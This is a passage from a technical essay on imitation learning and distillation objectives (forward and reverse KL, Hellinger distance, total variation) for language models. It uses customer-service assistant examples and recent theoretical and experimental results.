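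A short proof supports this. Write p for the teacher's probability of a token and q for the student's. The slope of forward KL with respect to the student's score for that token is q − p. The slope of reverse KL is q·(log(q/p) − K), where K is the reverse KL. In both cases, all the slopes are zero only when the student matches the teacher. On small artificial examples, the student reached the teacher's distribution, whatever its shape, within 200 passes through the data under both objectives.

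The proof assumes that training can adjust every score independently. But a network uses the same weights in millions of contexts, and an adjustment that helps in one may hurt in another, so training can converge while the scores are still wrong. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that the equivalence requires a student with enough capacity and exact optimization, and that large-scale distillation rarely has either. Wu and colleagues have shown that a softmax removes one obstacle to a perfect copy, but limited capacity and limited training time are separate obstacles.

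The slopes also show how a student can lose a mode that it is able to represent. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the student gives one of them a probability of one in a million. The slope for that token has a size of about 0.5 under forward KL and about 0.00001 under reverse KL, because the reverse-KL slope is multiplied by the student's own probability. Training with reverse KL therefore barely raises the token's probability at first.

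For an overused token, by contrast, reverse KL pushes harder than forward KL. If the student gives 1% to a token that the teacher gives one in a million, the push against it is about 0.01 under forward KL and about 0.09 under reverse KL. *ToDi* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues) likewise finds from the slopes that forward KL raises tokens the student underestimates and reverse KL suppresses those it overestimates.

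This fits Wu and colleagues' observation that, early in training, forward KL first corrects the student on tokens with high probability under the teacher, while reverse KL first corrects it on tokens with low probability. Developers usually stop long before 200 passes, so this early difference could matter in practice. The researchers distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model into a 120-million-parameter one using 20 passes, and a 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA into a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA using 10. They scored the students' answers to three sets of instructions by their overlap with reference answers, a measure on which the teachers score about 27 to 35.

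Reverse KL scored 0.1 to 1.7 points higher than forward KL in five of the six comparisons, and forward KL scored 0.8 points higher in the sixth. A weighted combination of the two, which gives forward KL more weight when the student is further from the teacher on the likely tokens, beat both in all six. The differences are modest and the measure is rough, since a student that has learned only one of its teacher's two ways of answering could still score well if that one resembles the reference.

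### A student that cannot tell two situations apart

Limited capacity affects a language model differently from the Gaussian driver. A typical failure is to treat two situations alike when the demonstrator treats them differently. Suppose an assistant can't distinguish two equally common kinds of refund request, so it must use the same response probabilities for both. The staff usually respond to kind A by asking for a receipt or approving the request, and to kind B by asking for a receipt or refusing it.

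| | Staff, kind A | Staff, kind B | Lowest forward KL | Lowest reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a receipt | 50% | 50% | 50% | 78% |
| Approves | 49% | 1% | 25% | 11% |
| Refuses | 1% | 49% | 25% | 11% |

Minimizing forward KL gives the average of the two sets of probabilities. Minimizing reverse KL gives their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1, which concentrates on asking for a receipt, the reply that the staff use in both situations. This looks mode-seeking, and it is sensible because that reply is reasonable for either customer.

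Now suppose the staff approve 98% of requests of kind A and refuse 98% of those of kind B, with 1% for each of the other two replies. Forward KL is lowest when the assistant approves 49.5% of requests, refuses 49.5% and asks for a receipt 1% of the time. Reverse KL is lowest at 47.6%, 47.6% and 4.8%. The assistant doesn't settle on one reply under reverse KL because no single reply suits both kinds of request. Its replies are more spread out than under forward KL, and it asks for a receipt nearly five times as often as the staff do for either kind.

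Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, found this reversal in a larger artificial model. Their student has a vocabulary of 64 tokens and must match a different teacher distribution in each of up to tens of thousands of contexts, using one shared set of weights. With few contexts, the student matched the teacher under either objective. With more, forward KL always gave the student higher entropy than the teacher. Reverse KL gave it lower entropy until the number of contexts grew too large or the teacher's choices too varied, after which it raised entropy as well.

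For forward KL they prove an exact result:

average entropy of the student = average entropy of the teacher + average forward KL.

The proof increases all the student's scores by the same small percentage. The slope of the average log loss under this change is the average score under the student's probabilities minus the average score under the teacher's. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal. Since a token's log-probability is its score minus a constant for that context, the student's average log loss then equals its average entropy. The average log loss is also the teacher's average entropy plus the forward KL, which gives the formula. The formula also holds for the wide Gaussian in the steering example, whose entropy exceeds the human's by exactly its forward KL of 1.61 nats.

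The formula also applies to ordinary training on human text, where log loss has the same role. A fully trained language model's average entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and on eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. Entropy and loss agreed closely at the end of pretraining, even though pretraining usually stops before the loss has finished falling.

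They conclude from this that pretrained models tend to put probability outside what the data contains, rather than being too confident about likely tokens. That tendency would be unwelcome to anyone concerned with unhuman actions, but the entropy result doesn't fully establish it. An assistant that uses five legitimate replies more evenly than the staff do also has too high an entropy, even though it never does anything they wouldn't. The formula also doesn't help a developer tell how much of the log loss comes from human variety and how much from the model's error.

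### What the 2026 experiments found

Two recent studies separate the direction of the KL from the source of the texts on which student and teacher are compared. The texts can come from the teacher or from the student, and distillation on the student's own texts is called *on-policy*. Researchers had usually paired reverse KL with the student's texts and forward KL with the teacher's, so it was hard to tell which choice caused a difference.

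Zucchet and Linderman trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to match teachers with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion on mathematics problems, and tried all four combinations of divergence and text source with each teacher. Forward KL raised the student's average entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every case. The reversal in the artificial model, where reverse KL raised entropy, may therefore be rare in practice, though it could still occur in particular contexts. Using the student's own texts raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times as large. They ran each combination only once per teacher.

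Loss of variety can compound during training. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the student with extra information, such as a successful solution to the problem. When Zucchet and Linderman used self-distillation to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on chemistry questions, reverse KL made the model's entropy collapse because each less varied student became the basis for the next teacher. A divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL kept entropy stable.

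Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, with two learning rates and three runs per setting. With forward KL, average accuracy was between 71% and 73% regardless of the learning rate or the source of the training texts. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%, so reverse KL can do almost as well, but only with the right settings. On an arithmetic task, reverse KL did much better at the lower learning rate when the texts were close to what the student would write.

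They also checked how much of the teacher's variety the student kept, by giving it ten attempts at each arithmetic problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. When the student trained on texts it had written itself, forward and reverse KL gave similar accuracy on a single attempt, but forward KL was clearly ahead on ten. Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to match 7-billion-parameter teachers, showed the same effect. This is the loss of variety expected from reverse KL, which is mode-seeking.

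Another of their tests shows that losing a mode can be useful. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish, while the student normally reasoned in English. Three of the four combinations produced students that answered almost entirely in Spanish, but the student trained with reverse KL on its own texts mostly stayed with English. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that once an answer has begun in English, the teacher still gives an English continuation a fairly high probability, despite its instruction. The student then incurs little reverse KL by continuing in English, and training does not push it to add the Spanish alternative. This is an advantage if the Spanish stands for an unwanted habit of the teacher's, but the student will also fail to pick up a useful habit, such as asking for help.

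Wu and colleagues' claims about whether the textbook picture applies to language models make their work seem more at odds with these results than it is. Their artificial students could match the teacher perfectly and had time to do so. Zucchet and Linderman agree that the direction makes no difference when the student is already very close to the teacher, and prove that the two objectives then have nearly the same slopes. But the student has to be close in relative terms on every token, including the rarest. The average KL can be small even when the student uses a token a thousand times too often, which is also the kind of error that matters most for unhuman actions.

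The studies disagree about which direction of KL gives the better student. Wu and colleagues find a slight advantage for reverse KL, while Piskorz and colleagues find a clear advantage for forward KL. In Zucchet and Linderman's mathematics experiments, forward KL lowered accuracy during training and reverse KL raised it slightly. When they later sampled at a lower temperature, which keeps a model closer to its most likely tokens, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, above the original student's 42.9%. They therefore attribute much of the difference to the higher entropy of the forward-KL students, and warn that they hadn't tuned any of the settings for accuracy.

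Answer length may explain some of the disagreement. In the main tasks of Piskorz and colleagues, the teacher's answers average about 94 to 135 tokens, while solutions to competition mathematics are much longer. If a more varied student has an extra 0.05% chance per token of making a mistake that ruins the answer, it ruins about 6% of 115-token answers but 27% of 622-token answers. When Piskorz and colleagues repeated the comparison on mathematics problems whose teacher solutions average 622 tokens, reverse KL on the student's own texts did come out ahead at the lower learning rate. That result comes from a single run per setting, and none of their students had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

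## How close log loss comes to the best available imitator

When the policy class doesn't contain the human's policy, the most we can ask is that training ends close to the best policy the class does contain. Guarantees of this kind have the form

d(P,Q) ≤ C · (the smallest divergence that any policy in Π achieves) + estimation error,

where d is one of the four divergences and Q comes from the policy that training returns. The estimation error shrinks to zero as the company collects more conversations, but the *approximation factor* C stays where it is. With C = 1, a learner with unlimited data finds the best policy in the class. With C = 500, it may end up with a divergence 500 times larger than necessary.

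Both terms depend on the divergence d. The best policy under one divergence can be poor under another, as with the Gaussian driver. A rare behaviour missing from the logs also affects forward KL far more than Hellinger distance. Training with log loss can therefore produce a policy that is nearly the best available under one divergence but far from the best under another.

### How log loss can pick the wrong assistant

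Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when the best policy in the class has a squared Hellinger distance (Hel²) of ε², log loss can return one whose Hel² is of order min(1, ε²H). More data doesn't help, and the result holds even if every policy in the class gives a reasonable probability to each human action. For ε² = 0.001 and H = 500, the returned policy's Hel² can be of order 0.5. The best policy gives an action that the human never takes a probability of at most 0.1%, whereas a Hel² of 0.5 allows up to 44%.

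A simplified version of their construction shows how this happens. Suppose one customer in 2,000 writes in Welsh and the rest write in English. Each conversation is a single reply of 500 tokens, and the staff always give the same reply to the same message. Training can return only one of two assistants. The *monolingual* assistant copies the staff exactly in English, but in Welsh it gives each token of the staff's reply a probability of 10%. The *bilingual* assistant copies the staff exactly in Welsh, but in English it invents a discount code 40% of the time.

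| | Monolingual | Bilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss, in nats | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| Total variation | 0.0005 | 0.40 |

With enough data, minimizing log loss selects the bilingual assistant, even though it fails two customers in five and the monolingual one fails only one in 2,000. A single Welsh conversation adds 500 · log 10, or about 1,151 nats, to the monolingual assistant's log loss, which is still 0.58 nats per customer when averaged over 2,000 customers. The same conversation can add at most 2 to Hel² before averaging, however many of its tokens are wrong. The factor of H arises because log loss adds up the failure token by token, while Hellinger distance counts it once.

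In the original construction, the frequent mistake is milder, so the wrong policy has a much lower log loss than the better one, and sampling noise is unlikely to change which one log loss minimization selects.

Log loss has no finite approximation factor if the monolingual assistant gives even one token of the Welsh reply a probability of zero. A single Welsh conversation in the logs then makes that assistant's log loss infinite, so training selects the other assistant however bad it is. For example, an assistant that invents a discount code in 99.9% of English conversations has a log loss of only 6.9 nats. This can happen even when the replies are short.

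Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a matching upper bound. Suppose no action is more than W times as likely under the human as under any policy in the class (W is 10 in the example). The approximation factor of log loss is then at most of order H · log W / δ, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Statistical guarantees normally depend only on log(1/δ), and the 1/δ here reflects a weakness of log loss with little data. If the company has 20 logged conversations, there is a 99% chance that none is in Welsh, and training selects the monolingual assistant. In the other 1% of cases, one Welsh conversation adds 1,151 nats to that assistant's total loss, against about 10 for the bilingual assistant, which is enough to make training select the bilingual one.

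A form of cross-validation removes the 1/δ. The developer splits the logs into parts, trains a policy with log loss on each of several parts, and uses the remaining data to choose among the policies with a method that no single conversation can dominate. Removing the dependence on W is harder because it requires the demonstrator's probability for each logged action, which a developer has when the demonstrator is a language model but not when it is a person. The developer then trains on a mixture of the imitator's probability and a tiny share of the demonstrator's, so no token can have a loss near infinity. Neither change removes the factor of H.

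Foster and colleagues proved a bound for log loss that removes the H, at least in theory, by measuring the best policy's shortfall as a chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the average of P/Q over human conversations, minus 1. For the monolingual assistant, that average is about 5 × 10⁴⁹⁶.

### Better methods and what they cost

Another per-token loss would have much the same problem. Suppose the developer could calculate the squared Hellinger distance at each token and minimized the sum along human conversations. The monolingual assistant's sum would be 0.34, because its Welsh errors still add up over 500 tokens. A bilingual assistant that invented discount codes 30% of the time would have a sum of 0.33, so the developer would choose it instead.

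Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general version for any learner that chooses its policy one step at a time, from first to last. At each step, the learner may know the human's exact probabilities up to that point and may take its own earlier choices into account, but it can't look ahead. For every such learner, there is a case in which its Hel² is of order H times the best policy's. When policies share no parameters across steps, the result covers every method that minimizes a sum of per-step losses, as well as some interactive methods.

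The theorem is weaker evidence about practice than it may seem. In the proof's construction, the best policy's Hel² is 2^(−H), which for 500 tokens is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. A policy whose Hel² is 500 times as large is still a perfect copy for any practical purpose. The researchers point out this limitation and leave open whether a stronger construction exists. The two-assistant example doesn't have this weakness, but it applies only to particular losses, not to every per-step method.

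A method that looks at whole conversations can avoid the factor of H. The *ρ-estimator*, which Baraud, Birgé and Sart developed in statistics, compares each candidate policy with each rival. For every logged conversation it takes the ratio x of the candidate's probability to the rival's, and turns it into the score

(1 − √x) / (1 + √x).

A positive score means the rival fits that conversation better. The method adds up the scores over the logs and selects the candidate whose highest total against any rival is lowest. Each score lies between −1 and 1, whereas maximum likelihood would use −log x, which has no upper limit. One Welsh conversation therefore counts against the monolingual assistant by at most 1, compared with 1,151 under log loss. Each English conversation counts against the bilingual assistant by about 0.13, and there are 1,999 of them for every Welsh one, so the method selects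 the monolingual assistant by a wide margin.

For squared Hellinger distance, Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator has a constant approximation factor and an estimation error of order log(|Π|/δ)/n, the same order as for log loss in a well-specified class. The approximation factor in their proof is 68, so an ε² of 0.001 becomes 0.068. With a million policies and 10,000 conversations, the proof's estimation error is 0.54, compared with the earlier 0.0037 for log loss. These constants are probably far from the best possible, but the current proof gives only a weak guarantee at this sample size.

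The larger obstacle is computation. A developer would have to train the imitator against an opponent that keeps searching for the strongest rival, using scores that depend on the probability of a whole conversation and don't split into per-token terms. The method takes little compute with only a few candidates, because the work grows with the square of their number. A company that has already trained ten assistants could use it to choose among them, as the cross-validation above does.

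There is also evidence that no efficient method can do much better in general. Rohatgi and colleagues consider *autoregressive linear models*, in which each token's probability is a softmax of a weighted sum of fixed features. This is roughly a language model in which training can adjust only the last layer. They link the problem to *learning parities with noise*, the task of finding a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The learner sees random strings, each labeled by whether the secret positions contain an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the belief that no fast algorithm can find the secret positions.

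If a strong form of that belief is right, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor for these models, or even a factor that grows like a power of log H. This holds even for algorithms that may return a policy outside the class. The result doesn't rule out a factor such as √H. It also doesn't apply to a learner that can read the demonstrator's probabilities, so a company distilling one language model into another may have options that a company imitating its staff lacks.

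Rohatgi and colleagues found a partial improvement for models with only two possible tokens. Their algorithm learns tokens in blocks of K and has a factor of order H/K, so blocks of ten would reduce a factor of 500 to about 50. The computation and the number of conversations it needs grow very quickly with K.

### The same training, judged by forward KL

Xu and colleagues measure both sides of the guarantee in forward KL, and there log loss has a constant approximation factor, however long the conversations are. With unlimited data this is immediate, since log loss then selects the policy with the lowest forward KL. The theorem is about what happens with limited data. It assumes that log(P/Q) is at most G at every single step, for every policy in the class. For a class with shared parameters, the estimation error is then of order

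H · G · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

With 500 tokens, G = log 10, a million policies, 10,000 conversations and δ = 0.01, this error term is about 2 nats before constants, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to be informative. Reducing it to 0.02 nats would take a million conversations. The ceiling G applies to each step, so the bound has an explicit factor of H. That factor is not explicit under the whole-trajectory ceiling that Liu and colleagues assume for part of their work on reverse KL.

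Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound that also grows linearly with H for classes with a separate policy at each step, and argue that it extends to misspecified classes with shared parameters. They also show that no learner can guarantee a 1/n rate with an approximation factor of exactly 1. For any learner, there are cases where its forward KL exceeds the best policy's by an amount of order H/√n with at least some fixed probability. When two policies are almost equally good, chance variation in the logs can determine which one the learner picks. Allowing a factor slightly above 1 restores the 1/n rate but increases the constant in the estimation error.

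The approximation factors for forward KL and squared Hellinger distance can differ widely without contradicting each other, as the two assistants show. The staff in that example are deterministic, so log loss equals forward KL. Log loss therefore picks the bilingual assistant, whose forward KL is 0.51, over the monolingual assistant, whose forward KL is 0.58. The factor for forward KL is 1 because the alternative is even worse by that measure. By squared Hellinger distance, the bilingual assistant is about 450 times worse than the best policy in the class.

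The forward-KL guarantee still contains the factor of H, in its term for the best policy. Suppose a policy in the class has a Hel² of ε². By the pseudo chain rule, its per-token Hellinger distances along human conversations can add up to about H·ε². Converting them to forward KL multiplies the sum by at most 2 + log W, so the policy's forward KL can be of order H · log W · ε². Log loss guarantees a forward KL within a constant factor of that, and Hel² is never more than forward KL. With unlimited data, the guarantee of Xu and colleagues therefore gives a bound on Hel² of order H · log W · ε², as Rohatgi and colleagues found.

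Xu and colleagues call the factor of H under Hellinger distance "a metric-induced artifact". They prefer forward KL because its dependence on H lies in the estimation error, which more data can reduce. That is a good reason if the class contains a policy with a small forward KL. If the best available value is 0.51 nats, a constant factor helps little, since Pinsker's inequality then allows a total variation of up to 0.51. The true value for the bilingual assistant is 0.40, and measuring it with a different divergence would not stop the assistant from giving customers invented discount codes.

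The assistant selected by log loss may still be preferable, though. The monolingual assistant has lost a rare behaviour completely, which isn't apparent from its Hel² of 0.001. If the one conversation in 2,000 were a customer reporting a gas leak, a company might well prefer an assistant that handles it properly and makes more mistakes elsewhere. The approximation factor doesn't measure how much each kind of error matters to the company.

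### Training for total variation

Total variation limits the loss in any score between 0 and 1, so a developer who doesn't know which score will matter might want to minimize it directly. Statisticians have methods for this that tolerate misspecification. The best known is the *Scheffé tournament*, which compares candidates in pairs. In each pair, the winner is the candidate that more accurately predicts how often the logs contain conversations that are more likely under one candidate than under the other. For the two assistants, these are English conversations with the staff's usual reply. The monolingual assistant gives them a total probability of 99.95%, which matches their frequency in the logs, while the bilingual assistant gives them 60%.

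A tournament between all the policies of a neural network would take far too long. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the method also requires knowing how the environment responds. To predict how often an event occurs in a conversation of several turns, the developer needs the probabilities of the customers' messages. Log loss and the ρ-estimator don't require these probabilities, because they cancel. Total variation also takes more data, because of its slower 1/√n rate.

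Some researchers have instead designed token-level losses based on total variation. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) introduces one called TaiLr, which multiplies the log loss on each token by the weight

q / (γ + (1 − γ)q),

where q is the model's current probability for the token that the human wrote and γ is a number between 0 and 1. During training, the weight scales the adjustment that the token causes. With γ = 0, every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary log loss. With γ = 1, the weight is q itself, which corresponds to an estimate of total variation. In between, tokens that the model finds very unlikely have little influence. If γ is 0.1, a token with q = 0.5 has a weight of 0.91 and one with q = 0.001 has a weight of 0.01. The purpose is to stop strange or low-quality text in the data from distorting the model. At the start of training,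 however, the model finds almost every token unlikely, so the method needs a minimum weight to get going.

TaiLr makes the same adjustments, up to a constant factor, as applying log loss to γ + (1 − γ)q instead of q. This limits the loss on any one token, much like the smoothing that Rohatgi and colleagues propose. But because TaiLr adds the same amount for every token, a perfect copy of the demonstrator is no longer the best policy. Rohatgi and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a share of the demonstrator's probability instead.

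*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) calculates the optimum for TaiLr, which raises the probability of tokens that the human uses more often than 1/V, where V is the number of possible tokens, and lowers the probability of rarer ones. For the staff's 70/29/1 split in the refund example and γ = 0.01, the optimal assistant approves 71.1% of requests, asks for a receipt in 28.9% and calls a supervisor in 0.02%. Even this small γ removes 98% of the supervisor calls, although the class contains the staff's policy and the developer has unlimited data. This is a serious drawback for an assistant whose rare actions include asking for help.

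*EMO* (2023), which proposes a competing loss, argues that TaiLr brings limited improvement because in practice it reduces to a regularized form of log loss. TaiLr is also still a sum over tokens. Total variation at each token, summed along human conversations, is 0.225 for the monolingual assistant, so a bilingual assistant that invented discount codes in 20% of English conversations would score better.

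### When any correct answer will do

All these guarantees assume that the imitator should reproduce the human's whole distribution. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, argue that this is often unnecessary. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach and wording, and a user needs only one. Learning how particular people choose among them is much harder than learning what makes a solution correct. They therefore assume that a known set of rules, R, contains the true rule for which answers are correct, instead of assuming that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy.

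Log loss can fail even if every demonstration is correct. Suppose there are two possible rules for refund requests. The strict rule allows only asking for a receipt, while the lenient rule also allows approving the request immediately. The strict rule is the true one, so the staff always ask for a receipt, which is correct under both rules. If the policy class contains every policy that always follows one rule or the other, it includes a policy that asks for a receipt on every request in the logs and approves every other request. That policy fits the logs perfectly, so minimizing log loss may select it. If most future requests differ from the logged ones, the policy will usually be wrong.

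The policy class in this example is enormous, but Joshi and colleagues prove that log loss can still select a policy that is almost always wrong when there are just two policies and one question. Each policy corresponds to a rule and chooses with equal probability among all the answers that the rule allows. For example, suppose the question has 200 possible answers. The true rule allows 101 of them and a false rule allows 100, and the two rules have only one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives that answer. The false rule's policy gives it a probability of 1/100 and the true rule's policy 1/101, so log loss selects the false rule's policy, which is right 1% of the time, even though the true rule's policy is always right.

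Switching to another divergence doesn't help here. The policy for the false rule is also slightly closer to the demonstrator in squared Hellinger distance (1.800 against 1.801) and in total variation (0.9900 against 0.9901), while reverse KL is infinite for both policies. Any learner that selects the closer of the two distributions by forward KL, squared Hellinger distance or total variation will choose the policy that is nearly always wrong.

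Yet in both examples one answer is correct under every rule that fits the logs, so a learner that gives this answer is always correct. Joshi and colleagues construct a learner that doesn't try to match the demonstrator's distribution. In the basic version, it receives a question, gives an answer and then sees the demonstrator's answer, but never finds out whether its own was correct. If the demonstrator is always correct, the learner makes at most order log |R| mistakes, however many answers there are. For a million rules, log |R| is about 14. From n logged demonstrations, the learner's error rate is of order log |R| / n, and the guarantee weakens gradually if the demonstrator is sometimes wrong.

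This learner needs a manageable set of rules that contains the true one. If the rules are all the scoring functions that a large neural network can express, log |R| is in the billions, just as log |Π| was for policies. The guarantee also covers only correctness under the rule, and an answer can be correct under the rule even if no employee would give it. The learner therefore offers none of the protection against actions no human would take that makes imitation attractive.

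Joshi and colleagues treat a whole answer as one action, so the failures they describe occur at a horizon of one, where errors can't compound over later steps. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also examines the role of misspecification, in addition to horizon. In the example with 200 answers, the logs all contain the same answer, so more logs would never reveal which rule is true, but a verdict on just one of the imitator's own answers would almost certainly identify it.

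## Training with reverse KL

To minimize reverse KL, a developer has to know how likely the human was to take the action the imitator just took. The developer can't get that probability from the employees or their logs. Suppose a company has 10,000 logged conversations and an assistant that copies the staff, except that it deletes the customer's account in 1% of conversations.

| How often the staff delete an account | Chance that the logs contain no deletion | Reverse KL of the assistant |
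|---|---|---|
| Once in ten million conversations | 99.9% | 0.105 |
| With probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | practically 100% | 2.25 |
| Never | 100% | ∞ |

Logs without a deletion are compatible with a reverse KL of a tenth of a nat and with an infinite one.

More logs only move the problem to rarer actions. Liu and colleagues prove that for any number of logged conversations, there are two teachers that a learner often can't tell apart from the logs. With 10,000 conversations, the two teachers could reply identically in all but one conversation in 40,000. In that one, the first teacher passes the customer to the legal department and the second to the press office, and each is e⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than the other to make the other's choice. There is a 78% chance that the logs contain neither transfer, and then the learner has to guess. A wrong guess has a reverse KL of 1 nat, although the total variation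 between the two teachers is only 0.000025. Having the teacher report the probability of every logged reply wouldn't help, because both teachers give those replies the same probabilities.

Developers get around the obstacle by training a classifier to estimate P/Q, imitating a model whose probabilities they can read, or using a model trained on human data in place of the human.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

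In adversarial methods such as AIRL, the classifier that tells human behaviour from the imitator's is called the *discriminator*. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) explains how the discriminator's output relates to the missing ratio. Suppose the discriminator trains on equal numbers of human and imitator examples, and the human gives a certain reply 30% of the time and the imitator 10%. The best possible discriminator then gives that reply a 75% probability of being human. Those are odds of 3 to 1, which is P/Q, and the logarithm of the odds is the log ratio in reverse KL with its sign changed. The developer uses the log odds as a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the imitator to maximize it.

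The reward goes out of date as soon as the imitator changes, because Q has changed too. An identity shows how to correct for this. Let Q₀ be the imitator whose behaviour the classifier has seen. For any new imitator Q,

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q₀) − (average over the new imitator's behaviour) log(P/Q₀).

The last term is the average reward, and KL(Q‖Q₀) is a penalty for moving away from the old imitator. Arenz and Neumann work with an upper bound on reverse KL that has the same two terms, and show that AIRL optimizes it. If the classifier is perfect, any change to the imitator that raises the average reward minus the penalty lowers the bound, however large the change. The usual convergence proofs for adversarial methods allow only small changes.

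A perfect classifier is a strong assumption, because the ratio is hardest to estimate for behaviour that the human or the imitator rarely shows, which includes most unhuman actions. If 10,000 of the assistant's conversations contain 100 account deletions and the human logs contain none, the correct log ratio could be −11.5 or minus infinity. The classifier's estimate depends on its architecture and on when its training stopped. If the assistant deletes accounts only once in 100,000 conversations, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 10,000 contains no deletions, in which case nothing in the classifier's data discourages the assistant from deleting accounts more often.

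These methods also usually compare individual situation-action pairs, because standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward at every step. They therefore minimize the reverse KL between distributions of pairs, which can be as small as 1/H of the reverse KL between whole conversations, even if each situation includes the whole conversation so far.

### Learning from a teacher with readable probabilities

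When the demonstrator is a language model, the developer can compute P for any reply the imitator gives. On-policy distillation does this for text that the student (the imitator) has written.

Liu and colleagues describe several versions. Generalized knowledge distillation (Agarwal et al., 2024) can minimize the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's next-token distributions at each point in the student's text. The method Thinking Machines Lab described in October 2025 uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. This is enough to estimate the reverse KL at that point, which equals the average of log(q/p) over tokens drawn from the student. DeepSeek-V4 uses the teacher's full next-token distributions.

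By the chain rule, these per-token values add up to the reverse KL between whole texts. But Piskorz and colleagues point out that the usual training update isn't the gradient of that total. The update treats the student's texts as fixed, so it ignores how an early token changes the situations the student will face later.

Suppose the teacher handles a complaint either by troubleshooting or by offering a refund, each half the time. The student can copy the refund conversation perfectly, but once it starts troubleshooting, it lacks the capacity to get its remaining divergence from the teacher below 2 nats. Per-token training leaves the first choice at 50%, since that matches the teacher, and the total reverse KL is 1.0 nats. The total is lowest, at 0.57 nats, if the student starts troubleshooting only 12% of the time. MiniLLM, which Gu and colleagues published in 2024, accounts for this by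 crediting each token with the log ratios of the tokens that follow it. The resulting student is closer to the teacher in reverse KL but has lost most of its troubleshooting, so a developer may prefer the per-token method even though its gradient is less accurate.

### How close a student can get

Liu and colleagues (October 2026) study how close a learner can come to the best student in its class Π, as measured by reverse KL between whole trajectories. As in the previous section, their guarantees combine an approximation factor C, applied to the smallest reverse KL in Π, with an estimation error, which is C′ · log(|Π|/δ) / n for n training conversations. They vary whether the student or the teacher produces the conversations, and whether the teacher reveals its probabilities for all actions at each step or only for the action taken.

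Every version needs some limit on how large the divergence can get. Let K be the sum of the per-step reverse KLs along one conversation, so that the average of K over the student's conversations is the reverse KL. The weaker of the two assumptions is that, for every policy in the class, the average of K² is at most B times the average of K. If K is 1 in every conversation, B can be 1. If K is 100 in one conversation in a hundred and 0 otherwise, the reverse KL is still 1 nat, but B has to be at least 100. So B limits how far a student's divergence can concentrate in a few conversations. The stronger assumption bounds the likelihood ratio, with Q(τ) ≤ e^b · P(τ) for every trajectory, and implies the weaker one with B = 4(b + 1).

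| Who produces the conversations | What the teacher reveals | Assumption | C | C′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student or teacher | All probabilities | B | order B | order B |
| Teacher | Probability of the action taken | Ceiling e^b | order b | order b |
| Student | Probability of the action taken | Ceiling e^b | not determined | at least order b·m/log(em) |

In the last row, m is the smallest of the number of actions, the number of policies and e^b.

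The factors of B in the first row are unavoidable. A situation that comes up in about one conversation in n may never appear in training, and a student that mishandles it can lose around B nats there, so no learner can have a guaranteed estimation error below order B/n. The approximation factor comes from the same rare, large losses. If one student has K = 1 in 1% of its conversations and another has K = 100 in 1% of them, they go wrong equally often, but their reverse KLs are 0.01 and 1. Liu and colleagues prove that any learner with the best possible estimation error must have an approximation factor of order B in the worst case.

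The horizon doesn't appear in the table, but B can depend on it. If we know only that the reverse KL at each token is at most 0.2 nats, then B for a 500-token reply can be 100. With a million policies, 10,000 conversations and δ = 0.01, the estimation error is then about 0.18 nats before constants, which may be acceptable. The approximation term is a bigger problem, because if the best student in the class is 0.1 nats from the teacher, the guarantee is of order 10 nats. For squared Hellinger distance, by contrast, Liu and colleagues obtain constant factors using the student's own conversations, as Rohatgi and colleagues did using the teacher's.

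### When training keeps the wrong student

The common on-policy objectives lack even these guarantees. Liu and colleagues show this with a teacher, two possible students and two-step conversations. In the version below, half of the customers complain and half ask a question, and the assistant may offer compensation in reply. An offer to a complaining customer leads to a negotiation. In every other case, the conversation ends with a routine step that the teacher and both students handle identically.

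| | Teacher | Modest student | Generous student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers compensation after a complaint | 1% | 1% | 99.99% |
| Offers compensation after a question | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Gives way in a negotiation | 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 1 in 100 million |
| Reverse KL from the teacher | | 0.097 | 2.30 |

The modest student is terrible at negotiating but seldom has to do it, so its reverse KL is about 24 times lower than the generous student's. If training starts with the generous student, though, nearly every complaint leads to a negotiation. On such a conversation, the generous student's loss is 4.6 nats, for the offer it shouldn't have made. The modest student's loss is 18.4 nats, because it is scored on a negotiation it would almost never have started. On questions, only the generous student matches the teacher exactly. Training therefore keeps the generous student, which then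 produces more conversations of the same kind.

Only a complaint without an offer of compensation would count in the modest student's favour, and the generous student produces one only once in 20,000 conversations. The first 1,000 conversations therefore have a 95% chance of containing none. Had training started with the modest student, it would usually have kept that one. If the starting student is chosen at random, training has nearly an even chance of keeping the generous student, which is the worse of the two.

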